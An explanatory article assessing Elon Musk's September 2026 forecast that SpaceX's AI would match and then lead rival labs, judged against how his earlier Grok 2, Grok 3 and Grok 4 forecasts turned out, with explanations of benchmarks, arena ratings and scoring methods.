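# Elon Musk's September 2026 forecast that SpaceX would lead in AI within six months, and how his earlier forecasts for Grok turned out

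## What Musk forecast in September 2026, and what leading would mean

Elon Musk is the chief executive of SpaceX, the rocket company that has also owned the maker of the Grok artificial intelligence models since February 2026. On 24 September 2026, he forecast on X, his social network, that SpaceX would have a model comparable to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic within two to three months, and that it could lead the field in about six. Musk has been making forecasts about Grok for years, and the dates he gave for many of them have passed. Comparing those forecasts with what happened gives some idea of how far to trust the new one.

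### The posts

Musk first wrote that he was "cautiously optimistic" that SpaceX would have a model in the class of Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's GPT-6 in two to three months. Both were frontier models, with performance at or near the best available at the time. A user replied that it was all over for SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI company), because Anthropic and OpenAI would have something better by then. Musk answered that SpaceX would keep accelerating. He wrote that its AI work was only three years old, compared with six years for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI, and that SpaceX would reach pole position in about six months if its "second derivative" stayed strong. Forbes Italia's *Musk sfida OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) links to both forecasts, and IT之家's *马斯克：若保持强劲加速度，SpaceXAI约6个月后就能领跑* (2026), a Chinese translation of the thread, includes the user's reply.

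Musk posted the two forecasts about 37 minutes apart, according to the timestamps X builds into post numbers. So the bigger claim was a fairly quick reply to a heckler. Neither post names the SpaceX model that would fulfill the forecast, or a test for judging whether it had. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026) noted that this was Musk's own forecast, not a confirmed launch date.

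"Second derivative" comes from calculus. If a model's ability is a position, the first derivative is how fast it improves, and the second is how fast that speed is rising. A company can have a strong second derivative while it is far behind. Some invented numbers show what meeting Musk's two dates would take. Suppose the rivals are 6 points ahead on some scale and everyone starts out improving by 2 points a month. The rivals hold that pace, while SpaceX's pace rises steadily, by a third of a point per month every month. After *t* months SpaceX has gained 2*t* + *t*²/6 points, so it reaches the rivals' September level in about two and a half months. By then the rivals have moved on by 5 points, as the heckler said would happen. SpaceX draws level with them after six months, when *t*²/6 reaches 6.

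On these numbers, the two dates are fairly consistent, but only if SpaceX doubles its pace in six months while OpenAI and Anthropic don't speed up. If the rivals' pace rises half as quickly as SpaceX's, SpaceX doesn't catch up for eight and a half months. If it rises just as quickly, the gap never closes. The outcome depends on SpaceX's acceleration relative to its rivals', but Musk's condition covers only SpaceX's.

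The condition also makes the six-month forecast hard to refute. Even if Anthropic led in March, the forecast would not strictly be wrong if SpaceX's progress had lost some of its acceleration by then. Labs don't publish measures of that acceleration, so a forecaster could decide afterwards that the condition had failed and avoid being wrong. It seems fairer to note the condition but still judge the forecast by its date. The forecast about matching rivals is unconditional. Musk said he was "cautiously optimistic", which probably means he thought the odds were better than even, though he gave no number.

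Two to three months from 24 September is 24 November to 24 December 2026. Six months is around 24 March 2027, because Musk wrote "about".

### His reasons

The argument from age explains why SpaceX was behind, but it is weak evidence that SpaceX would be ahead by March, because a younger lab has to improve faster than older ones to overtake them, and being young doesn't make it improve faster. Musk had also used the argument in May 2026, with a longer timeline than September's six months. Peter Diamandis, the executive chairman of the Xprize Foundation, had suggested that Musk had to control the best hardware and didn't need the best model. Musk answered that his company was half the age of Anthropic and a quarter the age of OpenAI, and asked people to see where things stood in three years, according to IBTimes UK's *'xAI Is Half The Age Of Anthropic, OpenAI Is Four Times Older'*.

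Musk's other reason was SpaceX's skill at deploying hardware. "Hardware is hard", he wrote, and getting a huge amount of compute (the computing capacity used to train and run models) working quickly is even harder. Jin (2026), in *SpaceX собирается выпустить ИИ уровня GPT-6 и Claude Fable*, reports Musk's view that SpaceX had already shown it was very good at this. This reason is stronger than the one about age, since more compute lets a lab train bigger models and run more experiments. But compute is only an input, and SpaceX doesn't keep all of it for Grok. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic and Google among the customers of its cloud business, so SpaceX's skill at deploying hardware was also helping the companies that Musk meant to overtake.

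Forbes Italia noted that earlier in September Musk had backed a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI development needed to slow down. Musk's promise to keep accelerating was in tension with that position. If the leading labs had slowed together, the calculations behind his forecast would also have changed.

### xAI, Grok and SpaceXAI

Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later fell out with it, launched xAI as a rival in July 2023. Its stated purpose was to "understand the universe" (McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). Grok is the name of both xAI's family of models and the chatbot that runs on them.

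SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In June SpaceX went public, and in July the AI business formally took the name SpaceXAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. Grok 4.5 came out the same week. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, and two days later SpaceX closed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a start-up that makes AI tools for programmers. So when Musk wrote "SpaceX" in September, he meant the business he had called xAI a year earlier, and forecasts about xAI from 2025 concern the same line of models. Since June, though, anything he posts about Grok's prospects has also been a statement about a listed company, and some of its shareholders bought shares because of its AI business.

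### What it would mean to lead

Musk loosened the meaning of "lead" in the same thread. He wrote that once a model is far more intelligent than a class of tasks requires, the extra intelligence is pointless, and that nobody needs a toaster with the mind of Newton. This is a fair remark about products, but it is awkward in a forecast about taking first place, because it would let SpaceX claim the lead with a model that is less capable than its rivals but cheaper or faster.

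He had done something close to that six weeks before. Terzo (2026), in *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6*, reported that Musk called the new model "Objectively #1" on intelligence, speed and cost. According to the newsletter The Signal, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5. The Signal also reported that SpaceXAI charged $2 for a million tokens of input and $6 for a million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), while Sol cost $5 and $30 and Fable $10 and $50. A job with a million tokens each way would cost $8 on Grok, $35 on Sol and $60 on Fable. That is a big price advantage, even allowing for differences in how many tokens the models use on the same job. Whether it made Grok number one overall depends on what the buyer wants, but Grok wasn't first on intelligence by that index.

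The narrowest way to settle who leads is a single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which models are scored. The tasks might be mathematics problems with known answers, or real software faults that the model has to repair. A program or another model marks the results, and the score is usually the percentage right. A model that gets several attempts at each problem, more computing time or a web browser will often beat the same model without them, so two labs can report quite different scores on one test. Questions also leak into training data. Once the top models all score above 90%, the remaining differences may reflect mistakes in the answer key as much as ability. The lab also chooses which results to announce, so a company that trails on nineteen benchmarks can announce only the one where it leads. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* described Grok 4.5 as competitive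 on public benchmarks but seemingly worse in real use.

A composite index is harder to game in this way, because it combines many benchmarks into one score and an outside organisation usually runs the tests. Press coverage of these models tends to cite Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index on which Grok 4.6 scored 61. The weak point of any composite is its weights, which can change the ranking even when the models stay the same. If one model scores 90 on mathematics and 60 on coding, and another scores 75 and 72, the first wins by 75 to 73.5 with equal weights, but the second wins by 73 to 70 if coding counts double. Adding or dropping a benchmark can also reorder the top places, which matters for a forecast that runs for half a year.

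A ranking also depends on whether it counts models or companies. In July, Artificial Analysis called Grok 4.5 the "top non-Anthropic model". Three Anthropic models ranked above it, so Grok 4.5 was fourth among models and SpaceX was second among companies.

Arena ratings are based on people's preferences instead of an answer key. On LMArena, the best-known arena site, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site combines a very large number of these choices into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. The expected chance that model A beats model B is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time. A lead of 20 points means about 53%, which no ordinary user would notice, and the gaps at the top of the table are often about that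 small or smaller. An arena is good at measuring what people like in a short exchange, but less good at measuring whether a proof is correct or a program will still run next week, since most visitors won't check, and longer or friendlier answers tend to win votes. A model tuned for conversation can top an arena while trailing on the benchmarks, and the reverse also happens.

Usage and revenue measure what people adopt and what they pay for. They are hard to fake, but they depend on price, habit and distribution at least as much as on quality. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, Musk himself measures success in AI by revenue per GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. SpaceX can raise that figure by renting its chips to Anthropic, so in principle it could lead on Musk's preferred measure in a quarter when hardly anyone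 used Grok. Ehsan suggests that, by this measure, SpaceX's smartest move may be to help its rivals win.

All of these measures except revenue mostly cover models that outsiders can use. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) judged in August that the frontier labs still held "pole position", the phrase Musk would use in September, and had more capable models waiting, some of which they considered too sensitive to release. A company could therefore top every public table and still be behind. Musk's first post was about SpaceX *having* a model of Fable or GPT-6 class, so a model that exists only inside the company would literally satisfy it. But nobody outside could confirm that, so in practice the forecast can be checked only with a release, or at least results from an outside tester.

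A fair test would compare the capability of released models, with price as a secondary factor. That is the natural reading of the six-month forecast, because Musk named two rival models as his bar and was replying to someone who was talking about better products. A composite index is the best single measure of capability, and an arena rating is a useful check on it. To match its rivals, SpaceX would have to reach the level of Fable and GPT-6 as they stood on 24 September, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI have released since. To lead, it would have to be ahead of whatever its rivals are offering in late March 2027. Pole position in motor racing is only first place on the starting grid, so a lead of a few weeks ought to count.

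### Five verdicts

Musk's earlier forecasts are of three kinds. Rank forecasts, like this one, are about where Grok or the company will stand relative to its rivals. Release forecasts give a date for a named model. Output forecasts are about something the company builds or sells, such as computing capacity, regardless of what its rivals do. One set of five verdicts can cover all three kinds.

A forecast is *met on time* if the thing happened by the date Musk gave, and *met late* if it happened afterwards. The slip is the time between the promised date and the delivery. A forecast is *partly met* if only one of its two halves came true, or if it holds on one reasonable measure and fails on another. It is *missed* if the date has passed and the thing had not happened by early December 2026, and *still open* if the date hasn't arrived. A vague date counts as the latest day it could mean, so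 "this year" runs to 31 December.

A delay does more damage to a forecast that a model will lead than to a forecast that it will be released. If a model comes out six months late, users still get what Musk promised. But a model that would have been the best in the world in March may rank fourth by September, because rivals kept improving theirs.

On 5 December 2026 both halves of the September forecast are still open. The first has nineteen days to run.

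## The 2024 forecasts for Grok 2 and Grok 3

Musk made two forecasts in 2024 that resemble the two halves of his September 2026 forecast. In March he wrote that Grok 2 would beat the AI models of the day, which is a fixed target, much like matching Fable and GPT-6. In July he wrote that xAI would have the most powerful AI in the world by December, a target that moves whenever a rival releases something better. Both forecasts are old enough to judge. Newer models have long since replaced every model in this section, so the scores that follow help to judge what Musk said in 2024 but don't show what Grok or its rivals can do in late 2026.

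### Grok 2 and the meaning of "current"

On 29 March 2024 Musk posted, "Grok 2 should exceed current AI on all metrics. In training now." Lokmat Times' *AI chatbot ‘Grok 2’ now in training, will exceed all expectations* (2024) quoted the post the same day. The post gave no release date, but Musk had planned the release for May and in July postponed it to August, according to The Decoder (2024). xAI released a beta version in mid-August, which met the revised date but was about two and a half months later than first planned.

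"Current AI" could mean the models available when Musk wrote the post or those available when Grok 2 came out. In late March, the top two were Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4. TechSpot's *GPT-4 loses its position as "best" LLM to Claude-3 in LMSYS benchmark* (2024) reported that Claude had just passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, by 1253 to 1251. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had released better models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

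xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* gave results on eight benchmarks for models of both vintages, which makes it possible to check each reading. In the table below, the March column has the best score among GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The August column has the best among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 405B.

| Benchmark | Grok 2 | Best of March's models | Best of the newer models |
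|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.0% | 50.4% (Claude 3 Opus) | 59.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.5% | 86.5% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 88.7% (GPT-4o) |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 75.5% | 69.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 76.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| MATH (competition problems) | 76.1% | 72.6% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 76.6% (GPT-4o) |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 88.4% | 87.1% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 92.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
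| MMMU (questions with images) | 66.1% | 63.1% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 69.1% (GPT-4o) |
| MathVista (maths from images) | 69.0% | 63.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 67.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| DocVQA (reading documents) | 93.6% | 93.1% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 95.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Grok 2 beat the models available in March on all eight tests. Some of the margins were small. Its lead on HumanEval amounts to about two of the test's 164 problems, and its half-point lead on DocVQA could easily be noise. However, xAI took GPT-4 Turbo's scores from a version released in May, which was probably slightly harder to beat than the one available when Musk wrote the post. xAI chose the eight tests itself, and they aren't "all metrics", but leading on every one is about as strong a result as a launch table could show.

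Against the newer models, Grok 2 came first only on MathVista. GPT-4o beat it on four of the eight tests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it on six. The gaps were mostly small, so xAI was fair to describe the results in science, general knowledge and mathematics as competitive with other frontier models. But xAI also called Grok 2's performance on DocVQA, a document-reading test, state of the art, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher in xAI's own table.

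Grok 2 ranked a little higher in people's votes than on the benchmarks. LMSYS, the research group that ran the arena, had tested an early version under the name "sus-column-r". On 14 August it announced, in a post that Maginative reproduced, that the model had come third overall and second in coding after more than 12,000 votes. Wccftech's *Elon Musk Takes Aim At OpenAI & Releases Latest Grok 2 AI Model* reported that it was behind only Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and that it nearly matched GPT-4o. Grok 2 was rated higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as InfoQ's *Grok-2 Beta Version Released on X Platform* (2024) noted, even though Claude had beaten it on most of the benchmarks.

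Musk's forecast was met late if "current" meant AI as of March, and missed if it meant AI as of August. The March reading fits his words better. But people who read that a coming model will exceed current AI probably expect it to be the best one when they can use it, and by August that wasn't true. Both readings are reasonable, so the overall verdict is *partly met*.

A model with Grok 2's scores would have topped every row of the table at the start of May, the month Musk first had in mind, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until the middle of May and Anthropic didn't release Claude 3.5 Sonnet until June. The comparison is slightly unfair, since xAI may not have had a model that good in May, which could be why Musk delayed the release.

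### The July 2024 promise

xAI switched on its new training cluster in Memphis on 22 July 2024. In a follow-up post that day, Musk wrote that the cluster would give xAI a big edge in training "the world's most powerful AI by every metric" by December, as Data Center Dynamics reported. This was a much bolder forecast than the one for Grok 2. It had a deadline, and it covered whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might release before then.

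The post leaves some doubt about what had to happen by December, since it mentions training but not release. Musk was clearer in an interview that month with the podcaster Jordan Peterson. He said xAI was hoping to release Grok 3 by December and that it "should be the most powerful AI in the world at that point", according to Fortune (2024). This wording is more tentative than the post's, but it shows that he meant Grok 3 and expected people to be able to use it by then.

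xAI did not release Grok 3 in December. On 13 February 2025, Musk told a conference in Dubai that the model outperformed everything released so far and was weeks away, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). This time the model arrived sooner than he forecast. xAI unveiled it on a livestream four days later, and paying users of X began to get it on 18 February. Musk described it as "kind of a beta" and said to expect some imperfections, according to Deseret News (2025).

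Grok 3 came out seven weeks after the end of December, so the verdict on the date is *met late*. Musk would have missed the date even if his post was only about training. Analytics Vidhya's *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena* (2025) quotes xAI as saying at the launch that it had finished pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, about a month earlier. That puts the end of pre-training in mid-January, and xAI was still training the model when it came out.

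### What Grok 3 scored at launch

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gave separate results for two ways of using the model. In the ordinary mode Grok 3 answered straight away. On GPQA it scored 75.4%, while the best rival in xAI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 65.0%. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, it scored 52.2% and the best rival 39.2%. Those are big leads. On MMLU-Pro and MMMU it was ahead of Gemini 2.0 by less than a point. On SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, Gemini 2.0 won by 44.3% to 43.6%.

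In "Think" mode, the model worked through a problem for up to several minutes before answering. xAI reported 84.6% on GPQA, 79.4% on a programming benchmark called LiveCodeBench, and 93.3% on the 2025 AIME. The AIME result got the most attention, partly because the exam was only a week old, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers during most of its training. In the arena, Grok 3 was rated 1402 and ranked first in every category.

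Outside reviewers rated Grok 3 highly, though less highly than xAI did. In *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged it state of the art on some important benchmarks among models that people could use. OpenAI had already announced clearly higher scores for o3, which was not yet on sale. Lambert noted that xAI's launch presentation covered only four evaluations, while models such as DeepSeek R1 came with 10 to 20, and he thought it very likely that Grok 3 didn't beat its peers in every category. He also quoted a review by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who had used Grok 3 for about two hours. Karpathy placed its Think mode around the level of o1-pro, OpenAI's strongest product at the time, and called it incredible that a team had reached that level after starting from scratch about a year before.

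### One attempt or 64

The 93.3% on the AIME started a public argument within days, which involved two ways of scoring a model. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 measures how often a single attempt is right. For cons@64, short for "consensus at 64", the model attempts each question 64 times, and the tester marks only the most common answer.

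Taking the majority answer can raise a score a great deal without any change to the model. Suppose a model solves a problem on 40% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are spread over dozens of different numbers. Its expected score on one attempt is 0.4. In 64 attempts, the right answer appears about 26 times and no wrong answer comes close, so the majority answer is almost always right and the expected score is nearly 1. If all the wrong attempts gave the same number, that number would usually win, and the expected score would fall to about 0.05. But AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so different mistakes can lead to many different wrong answers.

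Data Phoenix set out the figures in the dispute. The rival was o3-mini (high), a smaller OpenAI reasoning model on its most thorough setting.

| Model | Majority of 64 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90.8% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini (high) | – | 86.6% |

People were comparing the two Grok scores in the first column with the OpenAI score in the second, which puts Grok 3 first, Grok 3 mini second and o3-mini third. With one attempt each, the order is reversed. The AIME has 30 questions across its two papers, so Grok 3's 93.3% would be 28 right answers and its 77.3% about 23, while o3-mini would have 26.

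Boris Power of OpenAI wrote on 20 February that it was disappointing to see the incentives for the Grok team to "cheat and deceive in evals". He claimed that o3-mini was better in every evaluation, but called Grok 3 a decent model. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied: "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used." LatestLY reproduced both posts.

Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had published scores of this kind, but it had used them for a different purpose. As Data Phoenix explained, OpenAI wanted to show that o3-mini could beat its older model o1 with a single attempt, even when o1 had 64. OpenAI therefore gave the extra attempts to the model it expected to lose, whereas xAI gave them to the model it was promoting. Still, xAI published the single-attempt scores in the same announcement, and careful readers of the chart could find them. "Misleading" seems fair,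 but "cheat" seems too strong.

Even a comparison at one attempt each isn't completely fair, because some models use much more computing per answer than others. Several people in the argument pointed out that scores mean little unless the amount of computing is also reported, and xAI hadn't reported it.

Later tests by outsiders support xAI's single-attempt figures. MathArena tests models on new mathematics contests soon after they take place, before the questions can leak into training data. It gave Grok 3 mini 81.7% on the 2025 AIME, close to the 82% xAI had reported (results reprinted in *The Mathematician's Assistant*, 2025). *MathArena* (2025) reports that Grok 3 mini scored 74.2% and o3-mini (high) 67.5% on a contest run by Harvard and MIT students. The margins of error were about eight points either way, so the difference could be chance, but the result suggests that Power was also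 exaggerating when he wrote that o3-mini was better at everything. The comparison mattered much less by the end of spring, because OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini, which averaged over 87% across four contests while Grok 3 mini averaged about 80%.

### Five weeks at the top

Grok 3's clearest first place was in the arena, where it led the next model by only about 20 points. Lambert noted that Gemini 2.0 Pro had also ranked first in every category only a few weeks earlier, so the top-ranked model was already changing quickly.

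OpenAI's GPT-4.5 joined the Chatbot Arena leaderboard on 3 March 2025. A newer version of Grok 3 entered at the same time, and the two tied for first place overall, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*. Sharma (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!*, wrongly wrote that GPT-4.5 had a substantial lead. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) includes a table from about 8 March in which Grok 3 has 1412 points and GPT-4.5 has 1411, with margins of error of around ten points.

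Google ended the tie on 25 March by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went straight to first place. It was about 40 points ahead of both Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 (Analytics Vidhya, *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump*, 2025), a gap at which voters would choose it over either one about 56% of the time. In Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote that it also led on GPQA and the 2025 AIME without majority voting. Grok 3 had been first in the arena for five weeks, sharing the position with GPT-4.5 for the last three.

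Grok 3 declined slowly after that. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Tencent, includes the arena table of 18 May in an appendix. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1446 points in it and Grok 3 has 1399. Two OpenAI models are slightly above Grok 3, but by so little that the site ranked all three joint second. Grok 3 was still a strong model after three months, though it had not been the best for long.

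Musk's "most powerful" forecast was *partly met*, and late. Grok 3 ranked first in human preference, and it led the non-reasoning models in xAI's table on most tests. On the AIME it was behind o3-mini unless it was given extra attempts. It was also behind o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. Leaving o3 out is reasonable if the forecast was about products, but Musk's July post referred to "the world's most powerful AI", which covers unreleased models too. The forecast was false on 31 December, the date he had given, because the best model xAI had released by then was Grok 2.

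The episode is also a test of the argument about hardware that Musk would use again in September 2026. xAI reported that it had trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of earlier state-of-the-art models. Lambert thought this scale was the simplest explanation for the results, although better techniques might have contributed more than outsiders could see. He judged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still more efficient at training. xAI took first place in the arena less than seven months after switching on the cluster, which is good evidence that it could use hardware to catch up fast. The evidence that hardware could keep it in front is weaker, since Google passed it five weeks later.

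### "Every metric"

The verdict on "every metric" is *missed*, because Gemini 2.0 beat Grok 3 on SimpleQA in xAI's own launch table. The margin was only 0.7 points, but a loss by any margin makes the forecast wrong.

The phrase would be a problem for any forecaster. Suppose a model is the best in the world and has a 90% chance of coming first on any given test. If the tests are independent, its chance of winning all of eight tests is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and its chance of winning all of 20 is about 12%. Real benchmarks overlap a good deal, so the true odds would be better, but they still get worse with each added test. Nobody has a complete list of metrics, either. Price and speed are also metrics, and a model that thinks for several minutes to get a better mark in mathematics will usually do worse on both.

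Taken literally, a promise to lead by every metric is almost certain to fail, even for a company that does take the lead. Most readers sense this and sensibly take it to mean something like "the best overall", but that lets the forecaster get attention for the strong claim while being judged on the weaker one. And because labs choose which results to announce, each new win seems to bring the promise closer, although no number of wins can fulfil it if the company trails on even one metric.

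The phrase "all metrics" was less of a problem in the Grok 2 forecast, because the set of rivals was fixed. Anyone could run the same eight tests on the models of March 2024 and see whether Grok 2 had outperformed them. For Grok 3, both the rivals and the tests were changing. Musk left the phrase out of his September 2026 forecast, so SpaceX could take the lead and still lose on some benchmarks.

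## Grok 4 and the 2025 forecasts about rival labs

xAI returned to first place in July 2025, three and a half months after Google had overtaken Grok 3, and this time outside testers confirmed much of the result. Grok 4 is the strongest evidence in Musk's favour, because it shows that his company could lead the field on measures it didn't control. Within eleven weeks of the launch he made two bigger claims about his rivals. He said that xAI would soon be far ahead of everyone but Google and would then pass Google too, and that Anthropic had never had a chance of winning.

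### What Grok 4 scored

Musk presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and called it "the smartest AI in the world". He had promised a Grok 3.5 first, but xAI skipped it, as TestingCatalog's *xAI introduces Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy* noted. Strictly, the Grok 3.5 forecast is *missed*, but that seems minor because users got a bigger upgrade instead.

The company attributed the improvement mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model becomes more likely to repeat the reasoning that worked. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company ran this stage on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs and used more than ten times as much compute for it as before.

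| Measure | Grok 4 | Nearest rival | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 25.4% | 21.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | xAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 38.6% | 26.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | xAI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 15.9% | 8.6% (Claude Opus 4) | ARC Prize Foundation |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 73 | 70 (o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Artificial Analysis |
| Epoch AI's mathematics composite | 88% | 85% (Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini) | MathArena and Epoch AI |

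Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from the classics to quantum chemistry. The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model* reported that Grok 4 beat Gemini by 3.8 points without tools. That is a difference of 95 questions, too many to be due to chance. When the models could run code and search the web, the lead grew to almost 12 points. But xAI ran these tests itself, and the results had not appeared on the exam's public leaderboard when Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* covered the launch.

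xAI also announced a higher score for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that sets several copies of the model to work on a problem at the same time. Heavy got 44.4% with tools. xAI called it the first model to score 50% on the exam, but that figure (50.7%) covers only the questions without images. Using several copies is a bit like giving Grok 3 its 64 attempts at the AIME, so 38.6% is the fairer number to compare with one copy of a rival's model. The programmer Simon Willison couldn't tell whether some of the benchmark results in circulation were for Grok 4 or for Heavy.

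The ARC-AGI-2 result is more convincing. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Memorised facts are not much help. Greg Kamradt, the president of the foundation that runs the benchmark, told Scientific American that his staff had tested Grok 4 themselves, on puzzles xAI had no access to, and confirmed its results. Grok 4 solved only about one puzzle in six, but that was nearly twice as many as the next-best commercial model.

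Artificial Analysis also ran its own tests, and its index put Grok 4 three points ahead, with a score of 73. Willison quoted the figures and called them the most interesting independent analysis he had seen. The company has since changed the tests that make up the index, so that score isn't comparable with the 61 that Grok 4.6 scored in August 2026. In mathematics, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* combined independent results from several competitions, found Grok 4 ahead by three points, and called this a small step forward.

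xAI's launch page also gave results for Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Grok 4 finished with an average of $4,694, while Claude Opus 4 made $2,077 and human players $844. The average covers only five runs, though a lead that wide probably wasn't all chance.

### Where it did not lead

Grok 4 was weaker on some of the separate tests behind the index. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reported that Grok 4 led Artificial Analysis's tests in graduate-level science, competition mathematics and one coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench. It tied with Claude Opus 4 on MMLU-Pro, came fourth on HumanEval, and was behind OpenAI's small o4-mini model on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming.

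Grok 4 also did less well when ordinary users judged the answers. MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a bank's summary of arena results, lists it third in July 2025. In *Leaderboard of Legends*, Al-Sibai compared the arena ranking with Musk's boast and found it embarrassing. That seems too harsh, because the two models above Grok 4 were both versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so xAI was second among companies. Yupp, a newer site that also ranks models by people's choices, placed Grok 4 around the middle. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that this was far lower than the benchmark scores would suggest but matched his own testing.

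Some users complained that Grok 4 made simple coding mistakes that Claude and Gemini avoided, although others thought it just had different strengths. Alex Olteanu, a data science editor at the training company DataCamp, told Scientific American that Grok 4 was strong on mathematics and programming but fell short when he asked it to analyse a 170-page PDF.

The training method may explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs problems with answers that a program can check, and many benchmarks consist of such problems. A request to tidy up a large program or advise on a difficult letter has no set answer to check against. xAI more or less acknowledged this at launch, when it said it planned to move from "controlled domains" to complex real-world problems.

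Grok 4 didn't lead on every measure, but it was first on the leading composite index, so Musk's boast was defensible on 9 July.

### Four weeks in front

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 days after Grok 4. By mid-August, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5's top version first and Grok 4 second, according to *Musk says Google has ‘highest probability’ of being AI leader for now* (2025). xAI had taken the lead and lost it in little more than a month, as it had with Grok 3.

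Grok 4 did stay ahead of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, by about 16% to 9.9%, but it cost more to run. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* put the cost per task at $2 to $4 for Grok 4 and $0.73 for GPT-5. Divided by success rate, those costs come to between $12.50 and $25 per solved puzzle for Grok 4 and about $7 for GPT-5. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, Grok 4 scored about 68% and GPT-5 about 65.7%, and Grok 4 cost roughly twice as much.

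xAI had another good spell at the end of 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk* reported that Grok models briefly beat Gemini and ChatGPT on key tests, before Google's Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 took the top spots. Fortune (2025) wrote in November that Gemini 3 had won immediate praise for its reasoning and coding.

Grok 4's ARC-AGI-2 score was impressive in July 2025 but soon looked small. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's model 90.4% on the same benchmark in July 2026. Anyone who forecast in summer 2025 that xAI would lead a year later was implicitly forecasting that it would keep up with progress on that scale.

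### "Far beyond any company besides Google"

On 13 August 2025, when GPT-5 was already first on the index, Musk said Google had the "highest probability" of being the leader because it had the most compute and data. He made an exception for "real-world AI", probably meaning things like robots and self-driving cars, and said the position might change in a few years.

Ten days later he was much more confident. On 23 August, when he announced that xAI had made the older Grok 2.5 free to download, he wrote that the company would soon be "far beyond any company besides Google, then significantly exceeding Google". Mishra's *Musk Bets on Open-Source Grok 2.5 to Compete in AI Race* gives that wording, and Deep News' *Musk Announces Open-Sourcing of Grok AI Model* (2025) supplies the date and the word "soon". Musk added that Chinese companies would be the toughest competitors, because China has much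 more electricity than the United States.

The two August posts don't strictly contradict each other, since the second gave no date for passing Google. Both rest on the assumption that the lab with the most compute will probably win. If so, OpenAI's position at the top of the index in August didn't matter much, and Anthropic was hardly relevant. Musk was in effect naming xAI and Google as the two American contenders for first place.

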